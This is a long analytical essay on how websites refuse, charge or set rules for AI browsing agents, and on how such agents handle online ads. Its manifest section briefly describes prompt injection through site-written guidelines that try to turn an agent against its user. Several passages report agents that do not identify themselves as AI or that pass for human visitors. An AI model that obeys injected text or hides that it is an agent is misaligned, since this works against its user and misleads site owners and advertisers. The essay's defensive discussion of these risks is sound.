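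In a statement quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, gave a reason that many publishers share. He complained that AI companies had built businesses on training data "that they never paid for", taken from sites without asking permission. In Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web crawlers*, Moshavi of ICFJ+, which works with small news sites, beginning in Africa, similarly complained that AI bots scrape journalists' work for free while their newsrooms struggle to stay open.

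Thompson was complaining about training, but a subscriber's agent doesn't train a model by reading one article. An allowlist still excludes that agent along with training crawlers, because it blocks every program the publisher hasn't named. A publisher can defend this on practical grounds, since it can't see whether the agent's maker reuses the text.

Refusals also affect which sites agents read. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared robots.txt files and found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites refused 15.5 AI programs on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one. An assistant that follows these files will therefore have easier access to the less reliable sites. This harms the public, but it doesn't follow that reputable publishers should have to provide their work for free.

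### The refusals of autumn 2026

In October 2026 The Verge reported that large companies outside publishing had begun turning agents away, and Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes much of the article. JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab had confirmed that they kept agents out of customers' accounts. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets, and Yelp, the review site, admitted only agents that paid for its data. Amazon had blocked Meta's assistant Muse, and users reported that agents from xAI, OpenAI and Instinct couldn't use the store either.

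The banks gave security as their reason. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm stops dozens of attempts a week by AI assistants to move customers' money, according to a Taipei news report, *亞馬遜、Yelp聯手金融航空業 築牆封殺AI購物助手* (何, 2026). That figure doesn't distinguish attempted thefts from transfers that customers had asked their agents to make. Banks can't easily tell which is which, and a mistaken transfer may be hard to reverse. Customers can still let an assistant see their balances through Plaid, a service that connects apps to bank accounts. Letting agents read an account but not move money fits the security explanation fairly well.

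Banks may also have a commercial motive for blocking agents. Citigroup and Bank of America worry that agents will move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more, according to the Financial Times, as cited in 虎嗅网's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a Chinese commentary. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. By the commentary's calculation, paying 1.5% a year on all of it would cost them about $24 billion. That is an upper estimate, since many customers would leave their money where it is, but customers would gain whatever the banks lost this way. One test of a bank's motive is whether it admits an agent that identifies itself and has the customer confirm every transfer. Schwab is building its own controlled connection for agents and meanwhile directs customers to its own assistant, Charley, so whether it admits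 an agent may depend on whose agent it is.

Travel companies also have mixed reasons for keeping agents out. An airline sells seat upgrades and baggage while the customer is booking, and an agent told to find the cheapest fare will skip those offers. Delta has said that none of its partners may let outside assistants book for customers, though it is also testing a browser made for agents. 何 reports that Booking Holdings, which runs travel sites, refuses to work with agents because it can't guarantee hotel rooms, verify the traveler or handle complicated cancellations across several bookings. Those are real problems, but they haven't stopped Expedia, which has much the same business, from cooperating. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Why Expedia Won’t Fight ChatGPT’s Travel Ambitions*, contrast Expedia with Amazon, whose advertising income shopping agents could threaten.

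Yelp's reason is openly commercial. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, calls Yelp's position "a price list, not a principle", which puts it closer to the third view, that agents may enter if they pay.

Amazon complained that Muse hadn't identified itself as an AI and had no authorization to enter customers' accounts. It also said that such access broke the terms its customers had accepted. At the time of Digiday's report, Amazon earned roughly $56 billion a year from advertising, and that income depends on people browsing the store. An agent that identified itself would resolve Amazon's complaint about identification but wouldn't protect its ad income.

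Some sites block agents by accident. Human-verification prompts have stopped agents even at Walmart, which has partnered with Meta to let Muse shop on its site, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report. Parvez's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) lists sites mistaking agents for scrapers as one cause of blocking. Users told The Verge that Cars.com and the railway company Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, but these reports don't show whether either company meant to block them.

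Accidental blocks are a problem for this view because an agent that meets a CAPTCHA can't tell whether the owner meant to block it. To respect the owner's wishes, the agent would have to stop and tell the user either way, even when a site such as Walmart would rather have had the sale. Meta and several other companies are working on a common standard for authorized agents, according to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026). The standard could reduce accidental blocks if sites used it to publish clear permissions.

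### Whether refusals protect incumbents

Critics object that a right to refuse agents most helps companies that already dominate a market. EFF warns that both publishers and large technology companies threaten open automated access, including its use for comparison shopping. A store has reason to oppose a tool that finds the same product for less elsewhere.

Amazon is the clearest example because it has agents of its own. In 2025, while keeping other companies' agents out of its store, it began testing Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. By the standard Amazon wants Perplexity to follow, Buy For Me must identify itself and leave any shop that declines. If other shops are free to refuse and Amazon respects their refusals, its position is consistent, though it still serves Amazon's interests.

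Companies seem to favor open access to other companies' services more than to their own, and Meta is another example. Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that a company that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. Yet the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Meta for restricting rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp, according to AEI, an American think tank.

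Site owners can reply that a store doesn't have to let a competitor's salesperson work on its floor. A store can correct its own assistant's mistakes and see how it uses customers' data, but it can't do either with an outside company's assistant. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that many outside shopping agents gave wrong prices and delivery times. He also said that Amazon was talking to some of their makers and expected to find ways to partner with them. In the meantime, customers who want to use an agent can shop elsewhere. Muse can buy from Gap, Sephora and Best Buy as well as Walmart, and Shopify has opened its network of online stores to agents.

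The point about errors is a better reason to require accurate agents than to exclude all agents. The reply that customers can shop elsewhere is stronger, but it depends on how good the alternatives are.

### Whether a small publisher has a stronger claim

Market pressure limits what most sites can refuse. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent*, argues that when a site turns agents away, they don't complain but stop sending it customers. Ginzburg runs an AI company and so has an interest in saying this, but some evidence suggests that refusal hurts publishers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. That study was about crawlers, and refusing browser agents could have a different effect.

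Amazon faces much less of this pressure. According to Digiday, it controls nearly 40% of American online shopping, and 90% of its shoppers start their searches on its site. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Digiday that a platform like Amazon gains nothing from participating in shopping through outside agents. Refusing agents can also help Amazon slow the growth of a rival product, whereas a small newspaper that refuses them mostly risks its own income.

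The newspaper therefore has the stronger claim in two respects. It usually has no agent of its own to protect, and it may depend on advertisements that an agent's user never sees, whereas Amazon also earns money when an agent buys something. But Amazon and the banks face far more fraud, and their size doesn't make a security reason weaker. The newspaper may also be the only outlet that covered the tram line, in which case its readers can't go elsewhere any more easily than Amazon's customers can.

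In both cases, users can normally still open the site and do the task themselves, though for most people this takes more time. A refusal is a greater burden for someone who can't easily use an ordinary web page, perhaps because of a disability, and a site that blocks all agents can't make an exception for that person.

One way to reflect these differences would be to let every site refuse agents but have competition authorities step in when a dominant company does so to protect its own assistant. Small publishers would then never have to justify a block, whereas the proportional-restriction test that Pattison and colleagues propose would require them to. But antitrust cases can take years, and a company that makes agents could lose its customers before it won.

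## The view that agents may enter on declared and paid terms

People who hold the third view accept much of the site owners' complaint but don't think refusing agents solves it. A newspaper that turns away a reader's assistant earns nothing unless the reader then opens the page by hand. If it lets the assistant in for free, it usually earns nothing either. Supporters of this view propose that the site publish terms a program can read, that the agent follow them, and that a payment replace the attention the site has lost.

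In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that website owners now have two poor options. They can block all automated visitors, or they can build a system of accounts and access keys for the ones they want, which is too complex for most small sites. Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would follow a site's rules if the site provided them, much as the large search engines follow robots.txt.

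A site can charge for access only if it is allowed to block programs that don't accept its terms, because no company will pay for a page that the server would have sent anyway. If legislatures adopted the presumption against blocking that Pattison and colleagues propose, a newspaper could hardly charge a subscriber's agent for an article the subscriber had already paid for.

### Terms for using a text

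Cloudflare introduced its Content Signals, a set of preference signals for robots.txt, in September 2025. Until then, as Cloudflare (2025) described it, owners could leave their text open and risk unwanted uses, or put it behind a login and lose part of their audience. In July 2026 Lee and Becker added an optional field called "use", so that the line can now read:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
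```

The new field takes one of three values. Under "immediate", a program may interact with the page but may not store or reuse anything. Under "reference", it may index the page, quote excerpts and link back. Under "full", it may summarize and reproduce the text. Cloudflare now adds "use=reference" to the robots.txt files it manages for customers.

These values suit a search engine better than an assistant. Suppose a reader asks what the tram line will cost, and the assistant fetches the newspaper's article, answers in two sentences and deletes the text. It has stored nothing, which fits "immediate", but it has summarized the article, which Lee and Becker mention only under "full". Chen and colleagues found that some services keep the article to answer someone else's question half an hour later, which is clearly outside "immediate".

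The line is only a request, but Cloudflare says that a bot it discovers abusing the signals will lose its "Verified" status and, with it, access to the sites Cloudflare protects. To apply that penalty, Cloudflare has to find out what a vendor does with a page after downloading it. One way is to plant unguessable codes in pages, as Chen and colleagues did.

The IETF has been working on common terms for nearly two years, in a group called AI Preferences. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, traces the work partly to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its signatories, who include most of the largest American and European AI companies, commit to abide by the machine-readable preferences that sites express. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories in the group's current draft:

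| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| AI Training | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model |
| AI Use | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly |
| Search | Selecting content and directing people to it with a link; excerpts count, summaries don't |

An owner can allow or disallow each category or leave it out. The preference for an omitted category is "unknown", and the draft does not specify what a program should then do. If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies. A contract would probably override either statement, so the newspaper could disallow AI Use for everyone in its public file and sell exceptions privately. A companion IETF draft lets a site put its preferences in robots.txt or send them with each page.

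The group has provisionally settled most of its definition of search and made progress on training. Cooper reports that it is still arguing about AI Use, the category that matters most for assistants, partly over the exception for content that the user provides. A reader who pastes the tram article's text into a chat has clearly provided it, but an article that the assistant finds by itself has not come from the user. If the reader pastes only a link, the draft does not settle whether the reader has provided the article. A browser agent working on a page that its user already has on the screen is presumably closer to the case of pasted text. To define AI Use, the group must therefore decide how far a reader's own access extends to the reader's software.

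### The shared opt-out from training

On October 30, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal that covers training alone. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the specification. In place of a crawler's name, the owner writes the name of a use, as in Kelley's own example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line applies to every participating company that trains AI models. The second is a request not to train on anything on the site, and the third makes an exception for the press kit. A site owner no longer has to add each new training crawler to the file. The IETF group's draft contains a similar mechanism, but Cooper notes that many existing crawlers could read Kelley's version sooner.

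A publisher that already blocks all unnamed bots still has to add the new group. Specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* explains that a rule under the asterisk does not express a preference about training through this mechanism.

None of the four companies had fully put the signal into effect when they announced it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives their plans:

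| Company | When it will honor the signal |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft | From February 1, 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months"; no date given |
| Anthropic | Implementation had started by October 30, 2026; no completion date given |

The same three lines will have different effects at different companies. At Google, they will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, but they won't affect its ranking in ordinary search. Google will apply them only where the file has no explicit rule for Google-Extended, the company's existing name for its AI controls.

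*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes Microsoft's separate settings for training and for grounding, which means using a page to help generate an answer. A publisher could keep its articles out of Microsoft's training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them. A limited setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services it provides to others. Sites that rely on Microsoft's older opt-out tags, NoArchive and NoCache, must choose new settings by March 1, 2027, to keep their restrictions. Temporary grounding controls for those sites open on December 15, 2026, and expire on September 30, 2027.

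An opt-out from training doesn't cover visits triggered by a user. If the newspaper adds the new lines and a reader asks ChatGPT to open the tram article, ChatGPT-User may still fetch it, because answering a question from a page doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as voluntary and limited to training. OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls, but they may not stop the visit either. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI no longer commits ChatGPT-User to following robots.txt.

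Cooper also finds it notable that the signal has no equivalent for search, since Google and Microsoft have almost the entire web search market and could have agreed on one. She says the industry's attention has shifted from training to inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that real-time retrieval has become an important part of some licensing agreements. So the four companies have agreed on how a publisher can refuse training, but not on a common way to refuse real-time retrieval, which some publishers now sell.

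### Rules for what an agent does on a page

A browser agent also clicks buttons, fills in forms and posts messages, and robots.txt has no way to regulate any of that. Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, which they call a permission manifest. It sits at a fixed address, like robots.txt, and a page can point to its own version. One of their rules covers a button for publishing a post:

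```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "rate_limit": {
      "max_requests": 10,
      "window_seconds": 3600
    }
  }
}
```

The verb is the action, here a click, and the selector identifies the part of the page the rule applies to. An agent may click this button no more than ten times in 3,600 seconds (one hour). Other modifiers can limit the time of day or require a person to confirm the action. Because each rule concerns an action, a site can let agents read a form but not submit it. A travel site could let agents check for available seats but require the customer's approval before the agent pays.

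The manifest can also contain guidelines in ordinary language. One example is that agents should add "_bot" to the end of the username when they create an account. A site can direct agents to an API, a connection built for programs, which is usually faster and more reliable than clicking through pages.

The agent's software can enforce the rules about buttons and forms by checking the file before each action and blocking any that the site forbids. But the guidelines go to the AI model as text, so nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

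Some of the refusals of autumn 2026 would be easy to write as manifest rules. Schwab could allow agents to view an account but forbid them to move money. Walmart could state that shopping agents are welcome, so an agent would know that a verification prompt was probably a mistake.

A malicious site could also use the guidelines for prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI model mistakes for instructions to follow. Marro and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the manifest as untrusted input. But an agent should still obey some guidelines, such as one against sending unsolicited messages, and ignore others, such as one telling it to recommend the site's premium plan. Both could appear in the same format, so the agent has to judge whether each guideline limits its conduct on the site or tries to turn it against its user.

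Marro and colleagues have written a software library that lets agents read manifests, and a tool that generates manifests for site owners. They say the proposal's impact will depend on adoption, but give no figures for it. They also think the manifest suits shops, booking services and document archives better than sites funded by advertising, which can lose income even when an agent behaves well. For those sites they suggest charging for access.

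### How a program pays for a page

The rules for communication between browsers and servers have reserved a reply for payment since 1992. It is error 402, "Payment Required", and it never caught on because advertising and subscriptions came to fund the web. Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl, which the company announced in July 2025, revives it. With an invented price, a sale would go roughly like this:

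1. A program requests the tram article and identifies its operator in a way that can be checked.
2. The server withholds the article and replies with a 402 and a price, say one cent.
3. The program compares the price with the limit its operator has set. If the price is acceptable, it requests the article again and agrees to pay.
4. The server delivers the article. Cloudflare, acting as broker, charges the operator and passes the money to the newspaper.

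A program that states in its first request that it will pay can skip the refusal.

The newspaper charges per download, not per reader. If the service keeps a copy and answers fifty people from it, the newspaper still receives one cent. A sensible price would therefore depend on the permitted use. The newspaper could charge little for an article that the service deletes after one answer and more for one it may store, and the "use" values could distinguish the two cases. Marro and colleagues point out that Pay per Crawl controls only whether a program gets the page, not what the program may do there, so a site could combine Pay per Crawl with a manifest.

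TollBit, an American competitor of Cloudflare, runs a marketplace where publishers set prices for AI programs and the programs' operators pay for access. Large publishers more often negotiate contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credit for using OpenAI's technology. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Contracts like these can cover training, the display of articles in answers, or both, so the sums don't measure the value of an agent's visit.

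Revenue sharing comes closer to paying for agents' visits. In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, and promised participating publishers 80% of the revenue. It set aside $42.5 million for them and said it would count agents' actions on their pages as well as human visits and citations in answers. Perplexity was offering to pay for agents' visits, though it later said in its dispute with Amazon that an agent could make such visits with its user's permissions. Microsoft has also launched a program that pays publishers whose work contributes to Copilot's answers, according to thekeyword.co. Under any such plan, publishers largely have to trust the vendor's count of how often its software used an article.

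### Whether an agent should carry the ads

Charging agents for every page could make people pay for their choice of software. Someone who can read the tram article for free in a browser would owe a cent for having an assistant read it. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) reject such universal charges in *Towards an Agent-First Web*. They argue that an agent should owe a site whatever the person it represents would owe, which they call the agent-as-human-proxy principle.

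The proposal would keep a free tier and limit how many requests an agent may make. Publishers would sell paid content through subscriptions measured in tokens, the fragments of text AI companies already use to bill for their models. A subscriber's agent could read up to an agreed allowance. This would address one reasonable worry among publishers, that an agent might use a subscription priced for one person's reading to go through the whole archive in a night.

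The principle is harder to apply to pages funded by advertising. A person who reads the tram article for free still gives the newspaper a chance to show two advertisements. If the agent owes what its user would have owed, free access with a request limit gives the newspaper too little, because nobody sees the ads. The agent could make up the difference by showing its user the newspaper's ads along with the answer.

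The publisher, the vendor and the user would want different things from that arrangement. The publisher needs the ad to be visible and evidence that a person saw it, since advertisers won't pay otherwise. But the vendor controls the screen, and it may prefer to sell that space itself or may have promised its subscribers an assistant without ads. The user wants a short answer that no advertiser has influenced, and may switch to an assistant that leaves the ads out.

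Showing publishers' ads is harder still when an answer draws on several sources. If an assistant uses five articles about the tram, showing every publisher's ads could mean ten advertisements around two sentences. Showing only one publisher's ads would require a rule for choosing, and the vendor would probably write it. When most of the answer comes from one newspaper's article, a more workable version might show the newspaper's name, a link and a single sponsor's message. A vendor might accept this in exchange for free access, and carrying the ad would then take the place of a fee.

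### Who can get a good bargain

A small site has little to bargain with. Lee and Becker say its main problem is that nobody can find it, so it may accept AI training on its content in order to appear in search. It is also in a weak position to charge agents. If the regional newspaper asks for a cent, the assistant may answer from a local broadcaster's free page. The newspaper has more leverage when no one else has the story, but only until another site summarizes it.

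Small publishers could do better by selling together through a marketplace, much as songwriters license their music through collecting societies, but they would then depend on its operator. Cloudflare already sets the default blocks for many sites and runs a market for getting past them, which gives it considerable influence over both sides.

Payment can also favor the richest AI companies, depending on how they pay. A startup can't match a $20 million-a-year contract, but a developer with few users would owe little if charged per page. Identification may be a greater obstacle for small developers, since a broker has to know whom to bill. Lee and Becker concede that their system for passing trust between companies may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable".

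Users of free assistants might also be worse off. If reputable news sites charged and free assistants didn't pay, these users would get more of their answers from less reliable sites, which seldom refuse AI programs. A free tier like the one Bandara and colleagues propose would reduce this problem, but ad-funded publishers would bear its cost.

Critics object that the signals bind only companies willing to follow them. Keller and Thomson state that their vocabulary doesn't ensure that anyone follows a preference. Meta hasn't committed to the shared training opt-out, though its spokesperson said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Abu-Fadel quotes Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, calling the opt-out "window dressing". Bannister noted that the four companies hadn't promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers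 or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The technical lead of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted until an owner opts out.

Abu-Fadel also cites a count by ScalePost, which tracks AI visits to more than 50 publisher properties. Over 30 days, crawlers from the four companies made about a billion requests to these properties, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. The low share probably doesn't indicate neglect, because a crawler can read the file once and apply it to thousands of pages. It amounts to about 1.5 million readings, or nearly a thousand per property per day. Crawlers therefore opened the file often, but the count doesn't show whether they obeyed it.

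Voluntary signals can still achieve a lot if a few companies account for most of the traffic. Cooper thinks the training opt-out may become standard whatever the IETF decides, because the four largest search and AI providers support it. Marro and colleagues add that when compliant agents have rules to follow, sites can focus on blocking those that don't comply.

Voluntary compliance is harder to sustain with payment terms than with preferences about training, because a vendor that ignores payment terms gets the same article for less. An honest vendor would pay a cent for a page that its competitor takes for free, and would be unlikely to keep paying unless sites can recognize and block the competitor's programs.

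## What agents do with advertisements

Supporters of paid access want AI companies to compensate publishers for advertisements that nobody saw. The size of the loss and who bears it depend on what the agent does with an ad. If an agent never displays the ad, the publisher loses the income from it. If an agent clicks a paid ad that its user has no interest in, the advertiser pays for a worthless click. If an agent picks a sponsored product without saying that the placement was paid for, the user may get a worse deal than they would have found among the unpaid listings.

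The main experiments on agents and ads date from 2025, and the AI companies have since replaced every model tested. No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the click rates may not hold for current agents.

### Ads that never load

User-triggered fetchers don't run scripts, so they don't load most display ads, which scripts deliver. They can also miss part of the article for the same reason, and Chen and colleagues point out that the user isn't told when this happens.

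*When Bots Browse* (February 2026), by the publisher ThePricer Media, is the most direct study of what agents do with advertisements. The company put product references and links into three live articles, in fifteen formats, then asked twelve AI agents to read and report on the pages and checked whether each one mentioned the products. The study doesn't support the headline that the company based on its main result in its own summary, The Pricer's *AI Agents Can’t See 87.6% of Your Website’s Commercial Content*.

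The study paired each format with each of ten agents, and in 87.6% of the 170 pairings the agent didn't mention the product. (The company tested the other two agents, both Google's, separately.) The figure counts every pairing equally, and most of the formats were markup that human readers don't see either, such as product data written for search engines. So it doesn't measure how much advertising an agent would miss on a normal page, and it can't support the study's further estimate that 80–90% of the web's commercial content is invisible to agents.

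Two of the tests used material that a human reader would see. Five of the ten agents did not mention a product recommendation in the article's plain text, and nine did not mention a sponsored paragraph that a script added. According to The Pricer, most of the agents did not mention the paragraph because they download the raw file and never run the script, which fits what Chen and colleagues found. That doesn't explain why agents omitted the recommendation, which was in the file. Some may have read it and left it out, and the study can't rule this out because it recorded only what they mentioned. One agent mentioned none of the formats when asked just to read a page, but four when asked about products. Most users probably want product plugs left out of a summary.

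### Ads on a hotel-booking site

A browser agent loads the whole page, so it can use the ads. For *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock hotel-booking site with a banner for one hotel, a sponsored listing for another and a grid of ordinary listings. They wrote ten tasks, such as booking a romantic holiday or finding a hotel for Valentine's Day, and ran each task ten times per agent. Three of the agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ran through Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser. The fourth was Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time.

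The researchers then replaced the banner with one whose words were part of a picture, laid a clickable button over it, and ran the tasks again. These are the clicks in each set of 100 runs:

| Agent | Text banner: clicks on banner / sponsored listing | Picture banner: clicks on banner / sponsored listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 / 0 | 27 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 / 12 | 18 / 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 / 3 | 47 / 4 |
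| Operator | 47 / 20 | Not reported |

With the text banner, the three Browser Use models made about three-quarters of their completed bookings through an ad (65 of 84 for GPT-4o, 51 of 70 for Claude and 32 of 43 for Gemini).

The ads may have caused fewer than three-quarters of the bookings. The test had no ad-free version of the site for comparison, and the banner's hotel, a romantic place in Paris, suited most of the tasks and also appeared in the ordinary grid. When the banner became a picture, Claude clicked it less but picked the same hotel from the grid 24 times, and it referred to the banner's content every time it explained that choice. On a real site that charged advertisers per click, the hotel would have gained a guest partly through its ad, but the site would have earned nothing from the ad.

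A smaller change to the page gives better evidence that ads influence agents. For the two Valentine's Day tasks, Stöckl and Nitu put the Valentine's keyword in the sponsored listing's picture instead of in the banner's text. Operator then chose the sponsored hotel in 12 of 20 runs and Claude chose it in 8, though neither had chosen it before. GPT-4o's count rose from one to three and Gemini's from none to two. Ads had much less effect when the user set a clear limit. When asked for something cheap, the three Browser Use models picked the same €139-a-night hotel in at least 90% of runs, whichever banner was on the page.

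### Buttons that agents could find

A few months later, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) moved the test to a working copy of the website of the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung. The same three models each did ten tasks ten times, for 300 runs in total. Further runs followed with altered pages and with Operator.

In the tasks that could lead to a subscription, the three models clicked an "Order Now" ad strip at the bottom of the screen in 79 of 120 runs and a "Subscribe" link at the top in 40. No model clicked the banners at the sides of the page, which led to the same subscription offer.

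The researchers removed the strip and tried different ways of building the side banners. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which each agent clicked one:

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture that works as a link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with a button drawn in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real button laid over the picture | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
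| Off-screen text saying the ad is clickable | 9 | 10 | 10 | Not tested |

To a person, the drawn button would have looked almost the same as the real one, and the off-screen text would have been invisible. Wording alone wasn't enough, since no model clicked when the description was in a custom code attribute. The agents also settled for the first acceptable option. When both side banners had real buttons, they always chose the left one. No agent noticed an offer one screen further down until the task asked for discount codes. Claude then found it in eight of ten runs, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none.

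### Page code and screenshots

How an agent treats advertisements depends largely on how it receives the page. When a browser opens a page, it runs the scripts and builds a structured list of the page's contents, called the Document Object Model. *FP-Agent* distinguishes agents that read this list, agents that look at annotated screenshots, and hybrids that do both.

An agent that reads the list gets the text and type of each element, including off-screen text. The list labels a real button as a button but records a button drawn in a picture only as a linked picture. An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person sees, so it can read words in a picture but not off-screen text. On the newspaper site, Operator used the controls of a rotating ad and found the coupon code in every trial. Claude also found the code every time, but only because it was slow enough for the right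 slide to appear.

An agent that sees an ad won't necessarily click it. Operator could presumably read every side banner, but it ignored them all because the link at the top was enough for the task. The types also overlap. Browser Use mainly reads the list, but Stöckl and Nitu describe their agents as processing screenshots too, which may be how Claude found the Valentine's keyword in a picture.

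Fetchers belong to neither group, because they read the file before any script runs. This is the main reason *When Bots Browse* found that agents missed a sponsored paragraph that a script had added, while the two Austrian experiments found that agents clicked ads on sites built largely from scripts.

### Who pays for an agent's click

An advertiser that pays by the click owes as much for an agent's click as for a person's, unless someone filters it out. The advertising industry calls views and clicks that shouldn't count "invalid traffic". The Media Rating Council is the American body that writes the rules for counting and accredits the companies that do it. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that often can't be established.

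The industry divides invalid traffic into two classes, "general" and "sophisticated". Google's *General Invalid Traffic (GIVT) Clicks* describes the general class as traffic that routine checks and lists can catch, such as known crawlers and programs whose user-agent string isn't a browser's. The sophisticated class takes more work to detect. HUMAN Security, which checks ad traffic for bots, puts every major company's declared agents in the general class and undeclared or deceptive automation in the sophisticated one. Integral Ad Science, another such company, told Digiday that it reports declared AI agents as general invalid traffic, not fraud, "so advertisers do not pay".

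Filtering protects the advertiser but shifts the loss to the publisher. Suppose a browser agent signs its requests and opens the regional newspaper's tram article. A verification company removes the two ad impressions from the count, so the advertisers pay nothing and the newspaper earns nothing for serving the page. If the same agent passes for a person, the advertisers pay the newspaper as usual. An ad-funded site therefore earns more in the short run from agents that pass for people, though it could lose advertisers if they discovered how much of its audience was software.

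The rules also apply whether or not the agent's user wanted to buy anything. In the hotel experiment, most banner clicks ended in a booking. A company that filtered every declared agent would still discard those clicks, so the hotel would get its guest without paying the site. Paying a commission on completed bookings would avoid this problem.

These classes are older than today's browser agents. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) set the current standard, and the 2024 updates covered privacy limits, connected television and reporting by site, according to PPC Land's *Invalid traffic*. In July 2026, the Council's *MRC Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) listed agentic AI among the areas that needed new requirements. A first draft is due in early 2027, according to Rijo's *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft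 for first AI measurement standards* (2026). The work is mainly about AI that measures advertising, and it may not settle how to count agents that view ads.

The outcome depends heavily on whether agents identify themselves as agents. The bot-protection company DataDome found that 80% of AI agents don't do so properly, according to PPC Land's *AI bots crawl retail sites 198x more than Google new report warns*.

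### The attention-lemons argument

Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, works out what happens if advertisers can't tell agents from people. The name comes from a well-known argument about used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", will pay only an average price for either. Hasan applies this to ad impressions:

1. Agents make up a share *a* of all visits, and people make up the rest, 1 − *a*.
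2. An ad impression is worth *v* to an advertiser if a person sees it and nothing if an agent does.
3. Advertisers know *a* for the whole market but can't tell which impressions came from agents.
4. Advertisers compete with one another, so the price of every impression settles at its average value, *v*(1 − *a*).
5. A site with a share *s* of all visits earns *s* × *v*(1 − *a*), which falls as agents become more common.

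Suppose a thousand human impressions are worth $10, and a newspaper and another site have equal traffic. All of the newspaper's visitors are people, but 40% of the other site's are agents. Agents then make up 20% of the combined traffic, and advertisers pay $8 per thousand impressions on both sites. The newspaper gets $8 for impressions worth $10, while the other site gets $8 for impressions worth $6. Advertisers break even because they overpay for agents by as much as they underpay for people.

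If advertisers could tell agents from human readers, they would pay the newspaper $10 and the other site $6, which still adds up to $16. So in this model the confusion only moves money from sites with real readers to sites with many agents. The total falls because fewer people are looking at ads, and perfect detection wouldn't restore it.

Hasan also argues that people will use agents too much. They send an agent whenever the convenience outweighs their own costs, ignoring the *v* that the publisher loses. If the AI company makes a profit *m* on each visit, a fee of *v* − *m* per visit would make users take that loss into account. If an impression is worth one cent and the profit is 0.4 cents, the fee would be 0.6 cents. Hasan's theorem is that people use agents too much for any positive *v*, but the proof works only if *v* is larger than *m*.

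The paper's advice to publishers is to charge agents, which in the model always beats both blocking them and doing nothing. This result needs stronger assumptions. One is that an AI developer will pay any toll up to the value that the page adds over its next best source. That value may be very small if a local broadcaster has the same story for free. Another is that the publisher can collect the toll and keep selling the agent's ad impressions at the market price. But a publisher that charges an agent knows the visitor is an agent, and could hardly keep selling its views to advertisers as possibly human. Blocking does badly because, in the model, advertisers won't pay more to a site that has removed its agents. Blocking might be profitable if a verification company could certify that a site's audience was all human.

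Hasan shows that no ad-funded site can cover its costs once agents exceed some share of traffic. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that at least one site is profitable without agents and that none could survive on tolls alone. The model doesn't estimate that share.

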